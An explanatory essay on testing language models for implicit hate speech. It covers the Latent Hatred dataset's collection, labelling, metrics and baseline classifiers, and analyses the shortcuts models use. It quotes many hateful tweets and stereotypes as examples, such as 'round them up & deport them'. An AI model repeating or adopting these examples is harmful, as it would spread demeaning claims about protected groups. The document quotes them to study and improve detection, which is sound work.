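# Testing whether language models understand implicit hate speech and social norms

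## Background: implied meaning, social norms and benchmark scores

Implicit hate speech attacks people for their race, religion, gender or another protected characteristic in coded or indirect language, without slurs or open threats. Readers have to work out the hostile meaning, and software that searches for banned words tends to miss it. Researchers have therefore tried to train language models, programs that learn to produce and classify writing from large amounts of text, to recognise it. Related work tests whether these models can reason about social norms, the shared and mostly unwritten expectations about how people should behave. Much of this research draws on two datasets. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, collected tweets from American hate groups and had people label them and write down what the implicitly hateful ones conveyed. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues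 (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, had crowd workers write 292,000 one-sentence judgements of everyday conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

### Explicit and implicit hate speech

People disagree about what hate speech is. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another part of their identity. This is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal one.

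Part of the difficulty in defining hate speech is deciding whether to look at the words or the ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry compares "Arabs out of France", a slogan from a list of examples that various countries have punished or tried to punish, with the milder "Only French Nationals should occupy France". Neither contains a slur, so a definition based on derogatory words would exclude both. A definition based on the ideas a speaker conveys can include both, but then somebody has to decide where contentious political opinion ends and hate speech begins.

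ElSherief and colleagues classified tweets by the ideas expressed, so offensive wording was neither necessary nor sufficient for a tweet to count as hate speech. They told their annotators that explicit hate speech relies on particular keywords or openly expresses hatred, and that implicit hate speech makes the same kind of attack without either. Their example of implicit hate speech was the tweet "He Told The World: The Immortal Words of Adolf Hitler", which contains no explicit insult. One of their examples of "not hate" was a tweet whose writer swears at readers while calling black people brothers.

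### Pragmatic inference

Pragmatic inference means working out what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study such cases systematically. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers "I have to work", implying that she isn't going. On Grice's account, hearers assume that speakers are cooperating, which roughly means trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. Taken literally, Barb's reply doesn't answer the question, so Alan can keep assuming that she is cooperating only if he supposes that she means something more. He knows that going to a party is not work, so he can infer that she isn't going. Hearers make such inferences from the meaning of the words, the conversation around them and background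 knowledge they share with the speaker.

Barb can also take back the implication without contradicting herself, by adding "But I might be able to leave early". Speakers don't seem able to take back a slur this way. According to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a speaker who uses one and then says they meant nothing bad by it has still demeaned the group. But a writer who only implies the insult can deny it later, and ElSherief and colleagues note that extremist groups use coded language partly for this reason.

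Grice's theory has well-known gaps. "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, supposedly because a speaker who knew that all did would have said so. But by the same reasoning, the sentence should also imply that it is false that *several* athletes smoke, and hardly anyone hears it that way. Grice's assumption that speakers cooperate is also doubtful when their aims conflict. A defendant who is asked whether he was at the bank on the day of the robbery may reply that he took his mother to the hospital that day. Even if he hopes to mislead the jury, he still implies that he wasn't at the bank. General principles of conversation therefore don't determine exactly what a remark implies. Hearers also need to know what people usually mean by remarks of that kind, and competent readers can interpret the same post differently.

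### A tweet worked through

One of the milder examples in *Latent Hatred* is "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." ElSherief and colleagues classify it as inferiority language, their category for posts implying that one group is worth less than another.

The sentence literally means that the best places to live have white majorities and that there is a reason for this. The writer leaves out the reason. A reader could assume that white residents make a place good, or equally that governments and banks put money into white neighbourhoods and kept other people out of them. Under the second assumption, the sentence is a complaint about discrimination that would fit in a report on housing. The words alone do not settle which is meant, but the first assumption is much more likely because the dataset consists mainly of tweets from hate groups and their followers. That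 assumption implies that other residents make a place worse, so the target is non-white people, whom the writer never mentions.

For each implicitly hateful tweet, annotators wrote an implied statement that puts what the post conveys about its target in plain words. Each statement starts with the group, followed by a verb. The paper does not include one for this tweet, but a constructed example in the same format would be "Non-white people make places worse to live in." Linguists call such statements generics. They attribute something to a group without specifying how many of its members it applies to. Stereotypes often take this form, according to *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023), and the missing number makes them hard to rebut.

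An enthymeme is an argument with a missing part. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a tweet whose writer gives "I want to have babies" as a reason but leaves out the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. To limit subjective readings, the annotation framework behind that work requires the completed premises to entail the conclusion. This requirement would not settle the meaning of the housing tweet, because its conclusion is also missing and both readings are coherent.

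Leaving the premise out may also make a post more persuasive. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) cites Reboul's argument that readers who work out an unstated message take it for their own thought and believe it more readily. Hate speech datasets seldom record this reasoning. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024), which studies implied misogyny, addresses the criticism that annotation schemes leave gaps in the reasoning between what a post claims and what it implies.

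### Why norms come into it

Readers need social knowledge as well as English to fill the gap in the housing tweet. It helps to know the stereotype that connects non-white neighbourhoods with crime and neglect, and to know that people expect residents to look after the place they live in and blame them if they don't. A reader who knows this norm can see the remark about places as a judgement of their residents' worth.

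ElSherief and colleagues found some evidence that models lack this kind of knowledge. They examined 100 hateful posts that their best classifier had labelled harmless, and judged that 11% required common sense about social norms. One was "POC need us and not the other way around", where POC stands for people of colour. To see why this is demeaning, a reader must know that people tend to rank someone who depends on others below someone who provides for them. The sample also contained other difficulties, with coded symbols and irony each accounting for 15%.

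Social norms differ from habits in that they depend on what people expect of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) entry contrasts them with brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to do it. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. UNICEF's *Defining Social Norms and Related Concepts* adds that groups maintain norms by rewarding people who comply and punishing those who do not.

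Knowing a norm means knowing what other people expect, which can differ from what anyone privately thinks. In one survey, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Likewise, a model can correctly report what people disapprove of, but this doesn't show that it has moral competence, meaning that its answer is based on the considerations that make the act wrong.

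### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of test items with an answer key. Here the items are posts or descriptions of situations, and the key is a set of reference labels, usually assigned by human annotators. For *Latent Hatred*, three crowd workers judged each tweet to be explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and the majority judgment became the label. Research assistants trained for the task then sorted the implicit tweets into finer types. A model's score measures how well its answers match the annotators' labels.

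Researchers train a model on one part of a dataset, the training set, and score it on another, the test set, so that it can't do well just by memorising. ElSherief and colleagues used 60% of the posts for training, 20% for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 20% for the test. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) splits the same dataset at random into 80% and 20%. The two papers' scores come from different test posts, so small differences between them mean little.

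A fine-tuned classifier is a model whose training continues on labelled examples of the task. In zero-shot use the model gets only a written instruction and the post. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes one such task built on *Latent Hatred*: classify a tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, according to whether it attacks people for protected characteristics. (ElSherief and colleagues used "zero-shot" more loosely, for two ready-made classifiers trained on explicit hate, which they ran on the new tweets without retraining.)

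Fine-tuned and zero-shot scores measure slightly different things. A fine-tuned model can learn anything in the training posts that predicts the label, including accidents of how the researchers collected them. A zero-shot model can't learn these patterns because it gets no labelled examples, but it also can't learn where the annotators drew the line, and it loses points if it draws a reasonable line somewhere else.

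### Reading the scores

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, of which the annotators labelled 30 as implicit hate. The counts below are invented.

| | Model answers "implicit hate" | Model answers "not hate" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label "implicit hate" | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Reference label "not hate" | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (15 + 65) / 100 = 80%. This is only 10 percentage points above the 70% that a model would reach by always answering "not hate".

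Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right. The model flagged 20 posts and 15 of them were implicit hate, so its precision for implicit hate is 15/20 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the real cases that the model found, which is 15/30 = 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging every post or by flagging only the one it is most confident about.

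The same calculation for "not hate" gives a precision of 65/80 = 0.81, a recall of 65/70 = 0.93 and an F1 of 0.87. Macro F1 gives each class equal weight, however many posts it contains, so here it is (0.60 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.73. The model that always answers "not hate" has a macro F1 of only 0.41. This matters for *Latent Hatred*, where about 62% of the posts are not hateful, 33% are implicit hate and 5% are explicit hate. A model that labelled every post "not hateful" would have an accuracy of 62% but a macro F1 of roughly 0.26.

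All of these figures take the reference labels as correct. To find out how far annotators agree with one another, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The same table can illustrate the calculation if its rows and columns hold the verdicts of two human annotators. They agree on 80 posts out of 100. Of their 200 verdicts, 50 (25%) are "implicit hate" and 150 (75%) are "not hate", so two verdicts picked at random would match with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47, well below the raw agreement of 0.80. With three or more annotators, the observed agreement is the average over all pairs.

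The research assistants who sorted the *Latent Hatred* tweets into types reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.61 after training and 0.55 when the team checked again halfway through. In *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 for implicit hate. People who have studied the same guidelines still disagree fairly often about implied hostility, so a model that disagrees with the reference label is not always wrong.

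### Two routes to a correct label

A model could label the housing tweet correctly by supplying the missing premise and inferring the unnamed target. It could also give the same answer because it learned from the training posts that the word "white" tends to occur with the label "implicit hate". In that case the word is a surface cue, which correlates with the label but isn't the reason for it. Either way, the tweet is counted in the same cell of the table and raises the score by the same amount.

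ElSherief and colleagues saw signs of the second route in their own 2021 classifiers. The models wrongly flagged many harmless posts containing words such as "Jew" and "Black", which are common in the hateful tweets. They also tended to classify any discussion of diversity as white grievance, the category for posts that cast white people as the real victims of racism. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some of the strongest recent models come close to human performance on selected tests of implied meaning, while smaller ones often read literally or rely on shallow heuristics. A model could reach a macro F1 of 0.73 by either route, so the score does not show whether it understands implied harm.

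## Latent Hatred: how implicit hate speech was defined and labelled

The choice of tweets in *Latent Hatred* and the way people labelled them affect how much of a model's score could come from surface cues. ElSherief and colleagues began with 4.7 million tweets from American hate groups and filtered out most of those with openly abusive wording. Crowd workers and then research assistants labelled a small part of what remained.

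### The six categories

ElSherief and colleagues based their categories on social science research about extremism and on earlier studies of abuse detection.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Resentment of a minority's supposed privileges; presenting the majority as the real victims of racism | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" |
| Incitement to violence | Showing off the in-group's unity and power; praising hate groups and their ideologies | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" |
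| Inferiority language | Implying that one group is worth less than another, for instance by comparing it to animals or disease | The tweet about the "best places to live" |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group with crime, terrorism or other bad traits; Holocaust denial and similar falsehoods | A plea for someone to tell black people in Chicago to stop killing each other |
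| Threats and intimidation | Signalling that the target will suffer harm, loss or a violation of rights | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" |

Some of the category names are misleading. Latent Hatred counts a tweet as incitement if it glorifies a hate group or its ideas, even if the tweet doesn't call for anything. Its example of a threat is a policy demand, which qualifies because the policy would take opportunities away from the people it targets.

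Irony also differs from the other five categories because it describes how a post conveys its message rather than what the message is, so a sarcastic tweet can easily belong to two categories. The Disney tweet is ironic, but its complaint that the company passes over Americans would also fit white grievance. ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can overlap, but they count each tweet under only one. They also report that the taxonomy covers 98.6% of implicit hate in their sample, which matches the share of tweets that annotators did not label "other" (all but 58 of 4,153). Annotators could nearly always find a category that fitted, but they often disagreed about which one.

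### Collecting and filtering the tweets

The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, keeps a list of hate groups. It defines a hate group as an organisation whose principles, leaders' statements or activities malign a whole class of people, typically for characteristics they cannot change. ElSherief and colleagues took the eight largest ideologies on the list: white nationalist, neo-Nazi, Ku Klux Klan, racist skinhead, Black separatist, anti-immigrant, anti-Muslim and anti-LGBT. For each ideology they chose the three Twitter accounts with the most followers, as Qian, ElSherief and colleagues (2018) had done for an earlier dataset in *Hierarchical CVAE for Fine-Grained Hate Speech Classification*. They collected all 4,748,226 tweets, retweets and replies that these accounts posted from January 2015 to December 2017.

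To find tweets typical of each ideology, they looked for its characteristic words with a measure called the log-odds ratio:

log-odds ratio = log(odds of the word in one ideology's tweets) − log(odds of the word in the comparison tweets)

Suppose a word makes up 50 of every 10,000 words in anti-immigrant tweets and 5 of every 10,000 elsewhere. Its odds are about ten times as high in the anti-immigrant tweets, and the log-odds ratio is about 2.3. Rare words can reach extreme ratios by chance, so the method adds background counts to every word to pull the log-odds ratios of rare words towards zero. ElSherief and colleagues picked the top 25 words for each ideology from its nouns, adjectives and hashtags, and kept only tweets that contained at least one of them. The anti-immigrant keywords included "border", "illegal" and #noamnesty, and the anti-Muslim ones included "sharia" and #stopislam.

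Next they removed tweets that were likely to be explicitly hateful. They ran HateSonar, a classifier that sorts posts into hateful, offensive and neither, and discarded everything it classified as offensive. They also discarded any tweet in the other two classes that contained a word from NoSwear, a list of swear words, or Hatebase, a database of hate terms. So a tweet classified as hateful could stay in if it contained no listed word. In the finished dataset, 3.2% of the hateful posts contain swear words, compared with about 70% or more in two earlier Twitter datasets built from lists of offensive terms.

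### Crowd labels and expert labels

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled about 20,000 of the remaining tweets. They needed a long record of approved work and a score of at least 90% on a five-question test, which presumably meant getting every question right. They were told to imagine they were content moderators and given a definition of hate speech based on Twitter's policy. To explain implicit hate, the instructions included a quotation from the Republican strategist Lee Atwater, who described how appeals to racist voters had moved from slurs in the 1950s to abstract talk of "states' rights" and tax cuts.

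All three workers who judged a tweet agreed in 45.6% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.3%, so slightly more than half of the final labels were decided by a two-to-one vote. ElSherief and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.616, which they call moderate. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the tweets. Their figure is for the workers' averaged ratings, so a single worker's judgement would be less reliable.

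When crowd workers sorted tweets into the six categories, they agreed less than 30% of the time in three trial batches of around 200 tweets each. ElSherief and colleagues therefore hired three research assistants and trained them on seven pilot batches, resolving disagreements after each one. The assistants' overall kappa was 0.61 at first and 0.55 later, but agreement varied widely between categories. At the halfway check, kappa was 0.66 for threats, 0.63 for white grievance, 0.55 for stereotypes, 0.53 for incitement, 0.41 for inferiority and 0.31 for irony. Outside these checks, each assistant labelled a separate share of the tweets, so the category of a given tweet is usually one person's judgement.

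The assistants could also reject the crowd's labels, and they discarded 756 (15%) of the 4,909 tweets labelled as implicit hate because they judged them not hateful. They did not review the tweets that the crowd had labelled harmless, so this second stage could remove false positives but could not find hateful tweets that the crowd had missed. The assistants' agreement on "not hate" was also only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.55. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* reports several labels in the dataset that look wrong or open to dispute.

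### Enlarging the small categories

The 4,153 remaining tweets included only 57 threats, 134 ironic tweets and 241 examples of inferiority language. To enlarge these three categories, ElSherief and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the existing labels and ran it on 364,300 unlabelled tweets. For each category, they drew 1,800 of the tweets that BERT had assigned to it. They also took posts from two existing datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains posts from the social network Gab, and Social Bias Frames, which covers stereotypes in social media posts. After the research assistants had labelled the added tweets and posts, the number of implicitly hateful posts rose to 6,346.

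ElSherief and colleagues saw a risk in both methods, because posts that one classifier has found may be easy for other classifiers to find too, and posts from other datasets may have telltale features that a model can exploit. Their results are consistent with this concern. The last column below gives the share of each category that their best classifier wrongly labelled as harmless.

| Category | Tweets before | Tweets after | Share added | Missed by best classifier |
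|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 57 | 666 | 91% | 5.5% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 83% | 9.3% |
| Inferiority | 241 | 863 | 72% | 12.3% |
| Stereotypes | 1,032 | 1,133 | 9% | 23.3% |
| White grievance | 1,455 | 1,538 | 5% | 29.6% |
| Incitement | 1,176 | 1,269 | 7% | 36.3% |

The classifier did best on the three categories that consist mostly of added posts. Threats and insults to a group's worth may simply be easier to recognise, so the table does not prove that the added posts are the reason. Ease of recognition explains irony less well, because readers of the ironic posts have to notice that the writer means something else. The classifier may have learned the form of a joke. ElSherief and colleagues note that 31% of the posts in Social Bias Frames are questions leading up to a mean joke, and a model could learn to spot such questions without understanding the jokes. They do not report how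 many of the added posts came from Social Bias Frames.

### Counts that do not match

ElSherief and colleagues report consensus labels for 19,112 tweets: 933 explicit hate, 4,909 implicit hate and 13,291 not hate. These add up to 19,133, 21 more than the stated total, but an error of about 0.1% makes no difference to the results.

The size of the whole dataset is less certain. The paper gives 22,584 posts in a table that compares the dataset with others. *Implicit Hate Speech* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), the page where the data is distributed, gives 22,056. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* used 21,480. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) left out explicit hate and used 18,666 posts, of which 5,460 (29%) were implicit hate.

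These differences affect scores, because F1 depends on how common the positive class is. A program that flags every post has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of hateful posts. Its F1 is 0.45 if 29% of posts are hateful and 0.53 if 36.5% are, as in the original experiments. Two papers can therefore report different F1 scores for equally good models on nominally the same dataset.

### The 2021 baselines

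ElSherief and colleagues tested how well several systems could tell implicit hate from harmless posts. Two were ready-made tools, HateSonar and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. They also fine-tuned BERT and trained linear models, the simplest of which counts the words in a post and ignores their order. For their best system, they enlarged BERT's training data using back-translation, which meant machine-translating posts into Russian and back to produce paraphrases.

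They did not report how a trivial system would do, but the published figures are enough to work it out. If P is precision, R is recall and p is the share of hateful posts, then missed posts make up p(1 − R) of the test set and false alarms make up pR(1 − P)/P. Together they equal the error rate, so

p = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

BERT had a precision of 0.721, a recall of 0.660 and an accuracy of 0.783, which imply that the share of hateful posts in the test set was 0.217 / 0.595 = 0.365. The other systems' figures give nearly the same share. About 63.5% of the test posts were therefore harmless, and a system that always answers "not hate" would have that accuracy.

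| System | F1 for implicit hate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not hate" (calculated) | 0 | 63.5 |
| Always "implicit hate" (calculated) | 53.5 | 36.5 |
| HateSonar | 43.8 | 54.6 |
| Perspective API | 55.2 | 63.7 |
| Best linear model (word counts) | 64.4 | 72.7 |
| BERT | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| BERT with back-translation | 70.4 | 77.5 |

Of the two ready-made tools, Perspective API was about as accurate as always answering "not hate", and HateSonar was less accurate. However, the comparison is unfair to HateSonar, because the researchers had already removed from their sample every tweet that HateSonar classified as offensive.

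The word-counting model was 9 percentage points more accurate than always answering "not hate", and BERT added fewer than 6 points to that. So a model that ignores word order, and treats "they hate us" and "us hate they" as identical, achieved more than half of the improvement. ElSherief and colleagues take BERT's higher precision (72.1, against 61.4 for the word-counting model) as evidence of "compositional understanding beyond simple keyword-matching". This evidence is weak because BERT's recall was slightly lower than the word-counting model's, and a model that is sensitive to word order can still rely on phrases that tend to occur in hateful posts.

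The F1 scores in the table are for the implicit-hate class alone. Many later papers report macro F1, which also counts the easier "not hate" class. BERT with back-translation would score about 76 on that measure, so its 70.4 in the table is not comparable with later macro F1 scores.

Sorting hateful posts into the six categories was harder. The best system had a macro F1 of 58.6 and an accuracy of 63.8%, compared with about 24% accuracy for always choosing white grievance, the largest category. The F1 scores for the six categories range from 59.9 for inferiority to 69.8 for threats and average 64.2. The lower published macro F1 makes sense if it also includes the class "other", with an F1 of about 25. That class has only 80 posts in the whole dataset, so roughly 16 test posts seem to have lowered the macro F1 by more than 5 points.

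These scores are now of mainly historical interest, since much larger models have replaced the 2021 systems.

### Writing out the implied statement

Besides testing whether models could label posts, ElSherief and colleagues tested whether they could state who a post targets and what it implies, partly because such explanations could help moderators or make users reconsider a post before publishing it. Their reference answers were the target groups and implied statements that two annotators had written for each implicitly hateful post.

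The researchers fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, on sequences made up of a post, its target group and its implied statement. In the test, the models received only the post and had to continue the sequence. The researchers then compared the output with the annotators' wording using two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L. BLEU is based on the share of the output's words and short phrases that also occur in the annotators' wording. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

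GPT-2 did best. Its implied statements scored 58.9 on BLEU and 48.3 on ROUGE-L when averaged over both annotators' versions, and 75.3 and 65.9 when compared with whichever version was closer. Gaps this large suggest that the two annotators often wrote quite different things about the same post. The paper does not report how well one annotator's statement scores against the other's. This comparison would help because a model can hardly be expected to do better.

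Both measures score a statement by the words it shares with the reference, which is a poor guide to whether the two mean the same thing. For one post, GPT-2 produced "muslims are killers" where the reference was "muslims are violent", so two of the three words match. "Muslims are peaceful" would match just as well, although it means the opposite of the reference. The required format makes this worse because every statement begins with a group and a verb, so a model gets credit for copying the pattern.

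ElSherief and colleagues recognise that BLEU and ROUGE-L do not measure meaning, and suggest that the scores may be too pessimistic because GPT-2's statements fit the references despite the different wording. But GPT-2 got the target wrong in one of their own examples, a post that wishes for a man with a gun and warns white people that "they hate us". The reference names non-white people as the target, with the statement "non-whites hate whites". GPT-2 named white people as the target and wrote "white people are hated", which ElSherief and colleagues count as a paraphrase. Both statements describe the same supposed hatred, but a moderator who relied on GPT-2's answer would think the post attacked white people.

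### What the best classifier got wrong

In the 100 hateful posts that their best classifier missed, ElSherief and colleagues found seven kinds of difficulty, including the need for social knowledge.

| Difficulty | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of a person or group | 25% | The headline "three Muslims convicted" |
| Unstated link between parts of a sentence | 19% | "I like him and he's white", implying that he is likeable because he is white |
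| Colloquial or idiomatic wording | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
| Coded symbols | 15% | #WPWW, for "white pride world wide" |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| Common sense about social norms | 11% | The claim that people of colour "need us" |
| Metaphor | 7% | Calling a future without white people "mongrel" |

The shares add up to 109%, so some posts must have had more than one difficulty. The shares are also imprecise because the sample was only 100 posts. The 11% for social norms is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 19%.

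Another problem is that the table lists what the researchers thought a reader needs in order to see that a post is hateful, which may not be what the model lacked. The classifier may have missed the post about people of colour because it did not know how people regard dependence, or because the post contained few words that were common in the hateful training examples.

One way to find out is to supply the missing knowledge and see whether the score improves. ElSherief and colleagues tried something like this with two databases, Wikidata, which holds facts about people, places and organisations, and ConceptNet, which holds everyday associations between concepts. They looked up words from each tweet and gave BERT the average of the numerical representations they found. F1 did not improve (69.9 with Wikidata and 69.3 with ConceptNet, against 70.4 without either). But the test was crude, because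 only about half of the tweets matched a Wikidata entry, and the ConceptNet version combined around 14 entries per tweet into one average. Such an average is unlikely to express anything as specific as the norm that people who depend on others rank below those who provide for them.

In the six-way task, the classifiers wrongly associated incitement with any controversial topic, such as war, and inferiority with words like "wealth" and "valid". They raised false alarms over the names of minorities because hate groups mention minorities mostly to attack them, which makes those names good predictors of hate in the groups' tweets. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, describe this as the most prominent bias in existing datasets of this kind. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained a larger,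 much newer model on the same dataset and found that it still tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people.

### What the sampling built in

Because of the filters, "implicit" in this dataset partly means "missed by a word list", which is different from hate that a reader has to infer. In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) checked 2,500 abusive posts that came from five other datasets and contained no words from their list of abusive terms. On average, 14.5% were explicit abuse that the list had missed. The filters for *Latent Hatred* let through a similar share, with the crowd labelling 933 of the 5,842 hateful tweets, or 16%, as explicit.

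Having people make the final decision improves on using a word list alone, but some of the posts they labelled as implicit leave little to infer. One is "round them up & deport them", and another begins "muslims are always wanting to kill someone!" A model can classify posts like these correctly from their literal meaning, so it could score well on the dataset and still do badly on the posts that require inference.

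The filters may also have removed some groups' tweets more than others'. Hate speech classifiers can treat dialects differently, and *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) tests for this by comparing their predictions for tweets in language used by white and by African-American people. If HateSonar tends to mislabel African-American English as offensive, the filter would have removed a disproportionate number of tweets from the Black separatist accounts.

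Selecting tweets by keyword had mixed effects. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) recommends finding abusive posts with keywords that are not offensive in themselves, since this weakens the link between particular words and the label. Most of the keywords for *Latent Hatred* meet this standard, but some of the hashtags, such as #stopislam and #bansharia, already express hostility. Wiegand and colleagues deleted hashtags from their own dataset because they found that ones like #banIslam work much like abusive words.

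A few of the keywords are puzzling. The neo-Nazi list includes "india", "modi" and "bjp", India's governing party. The Klan list includes #opkkk and #hoodsoff, which belonged to a campaign by the hacker collective Anonymous to expose Klan members. Perhaps the researchers misjudged some of the accounts, or perhaps the accounts retweeted a lot of unrelated material. Either way, these tweets made the task easier for classifiers, because a model can label them as not hateful by topic alone. Cheremetiev and colleagues found 155 tweets on Indian politics in their test set, about 4% of the total, and noticed that the topic came up less often among their models' errors.

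Apart from those borrowed from other datasets, all the posts come from 24 accounts, three for each of eight ideologies. That is more than 800 labelled tweets per account on average. Wiegand and colleagues built their dataset with an average of 1.1 tweets per user so that models could not learn the habits of individual writers. Those habits may well be recognisable, since Qian and colleagues trained models to tell which of 40 hate groups had posted a tweet. If some accounts in *Latent Hatred* are more hateful than others, recognising the writer would help a model guess the label. ElSherief and colleagues do not mention using different accounts for the training and test sets.

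Because the hateful and harmless tweets both come from hate-group accounts, they cover many of the same subjects, and a model can't succeed just by learning to tell extremists from ordinary users. But the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary users' posts, where implicit hate is presumably much rarer and most mentions of minorities are innocent.

Finally, the dataset contains single tweets without their threads. The annotation screen shown in the paper includes only the tweet's text, and the instructions do not mention hate groups. Workers who saw the tweet about the "best places to live" would therefore not have known who posted it, which is the best clue to what the writer meant. Context can change many labels. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* describes an experiment by Menini and colleagues in which annotators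 labelled 18% of posts as abusive without the surrounding conversation, but 10% when they could see it.

Context can also reveal hostility. *CoSyn* (2023) gives the example of a thread in which one user states a fact about local customs, a second replies with a sarcastic remark and a third agrees. Neither reply is clearly hateful without the rest of the thread. According to *CoSyn*, most implicit hate speech online depends on the conversation in this way, and *Latent Hatred* leaves out such speech.

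## Kinds of implicit hostility and what each requires of a reader

Most of the six categories in *Latent Hatred* describe what a post conveys, such as a grievance or a threat. For testing models, it is more useful to sort posts by the information a reader has to add to recognize the hostility, because a model may be able to add one kind and not another.

### What the reader has to supply

Some posts use dogwhistles, expressions that seem harmless to most readers but carry a hostile meaning for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), which comes with a glossary of 340 of them, gives the example of "cosmopolitan" used to mean "Jewish". Insiders understand it partly because they recognise what sort of person is speaking. Other readers can look the word up in a glossary, but they still have to decide whether a particular writer means it in that sense, and most people who call a city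 cosmopolitan don't. A reader may also know some kinds of dogwhistle better than others. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, was much worse at recognising transphobic dogwhistles than racist ones.

Other posts allude to events. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, give the example "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which they say may allude to enslaved people thrown overboard during the slave trade. They also suggest that it may allude to the dumping of milk during the Great Depression, in which case it would not attack any protected group. A reader needs historical knowledge to recognize these possible allusions, and then has to choose between them.

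A figurative post requires the reader to replace the literal meaning. Wiegand and colleagues quote the sarcastic remark "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room", where the reader has to reverse the praise. *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a metaphor in which a "white rose garden" stands for an all-white community. Here the reader has to notice that the subject isn't gardening and then work out which features of the garden apply to people.

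Sometimes the missing information is in the conversation or an attached picture. "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", another example from Wang and colleagues, could be admiring a woman or mocking her body, and a reader can't tell which from general knowledge alone. Wiegand and colleagues sorted abusive posts from five datasets into subtypes but could not place 24% of them. Some of these were little more than "RIP" or "Ouch!", and many made sense only with a link or image that the dataset didn't include.

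Finally, a post can leave out part of an argument. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) discusses the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". This is an objection to hiring more women only if doing so would mean lowering standards, so listeners supply the missing premise that women are less qualified. Soft hate speech also relies on omission, but at greater length. It presents hostility as a reasonable argument from shared values and leaves the reader to draw the exclusionary conclusion. Each sentence may be acceptable by itself, and *SoftHateBench* (2026) reports that systems that detect open hostility often miss the same position when it is expressed this way.

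Many posts require more than one of these additions. For *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023), a linguist marked 1,238 implicitly hateful posts for 18 properties and assigned 3,695, or about three per post. Inference was the most common (59% of posts), followed by dependence on context (49%). Irony applied to 22%, knowledge from outside the text to 16% and metaphor to 8%. Only one linguist marked the posts, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed.

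### Where datasets draw the line

The simplest definition of "implicit" depends only on vocabulary. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) count a statement as implicit if it contains no profanity or slurs. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, about half hostile and half harmless for each group, so that a model could not guess the label from the group's name. By their definition, 98.2% of the statements are implicit. ToxiGen covers groups that other datasets often neglect, such as Native Americans and people with disabilities. But the researchers wanted statements that name the group, so the dataset largely leaves out posts that don't name their target, such as the tweet about the "best places to live".

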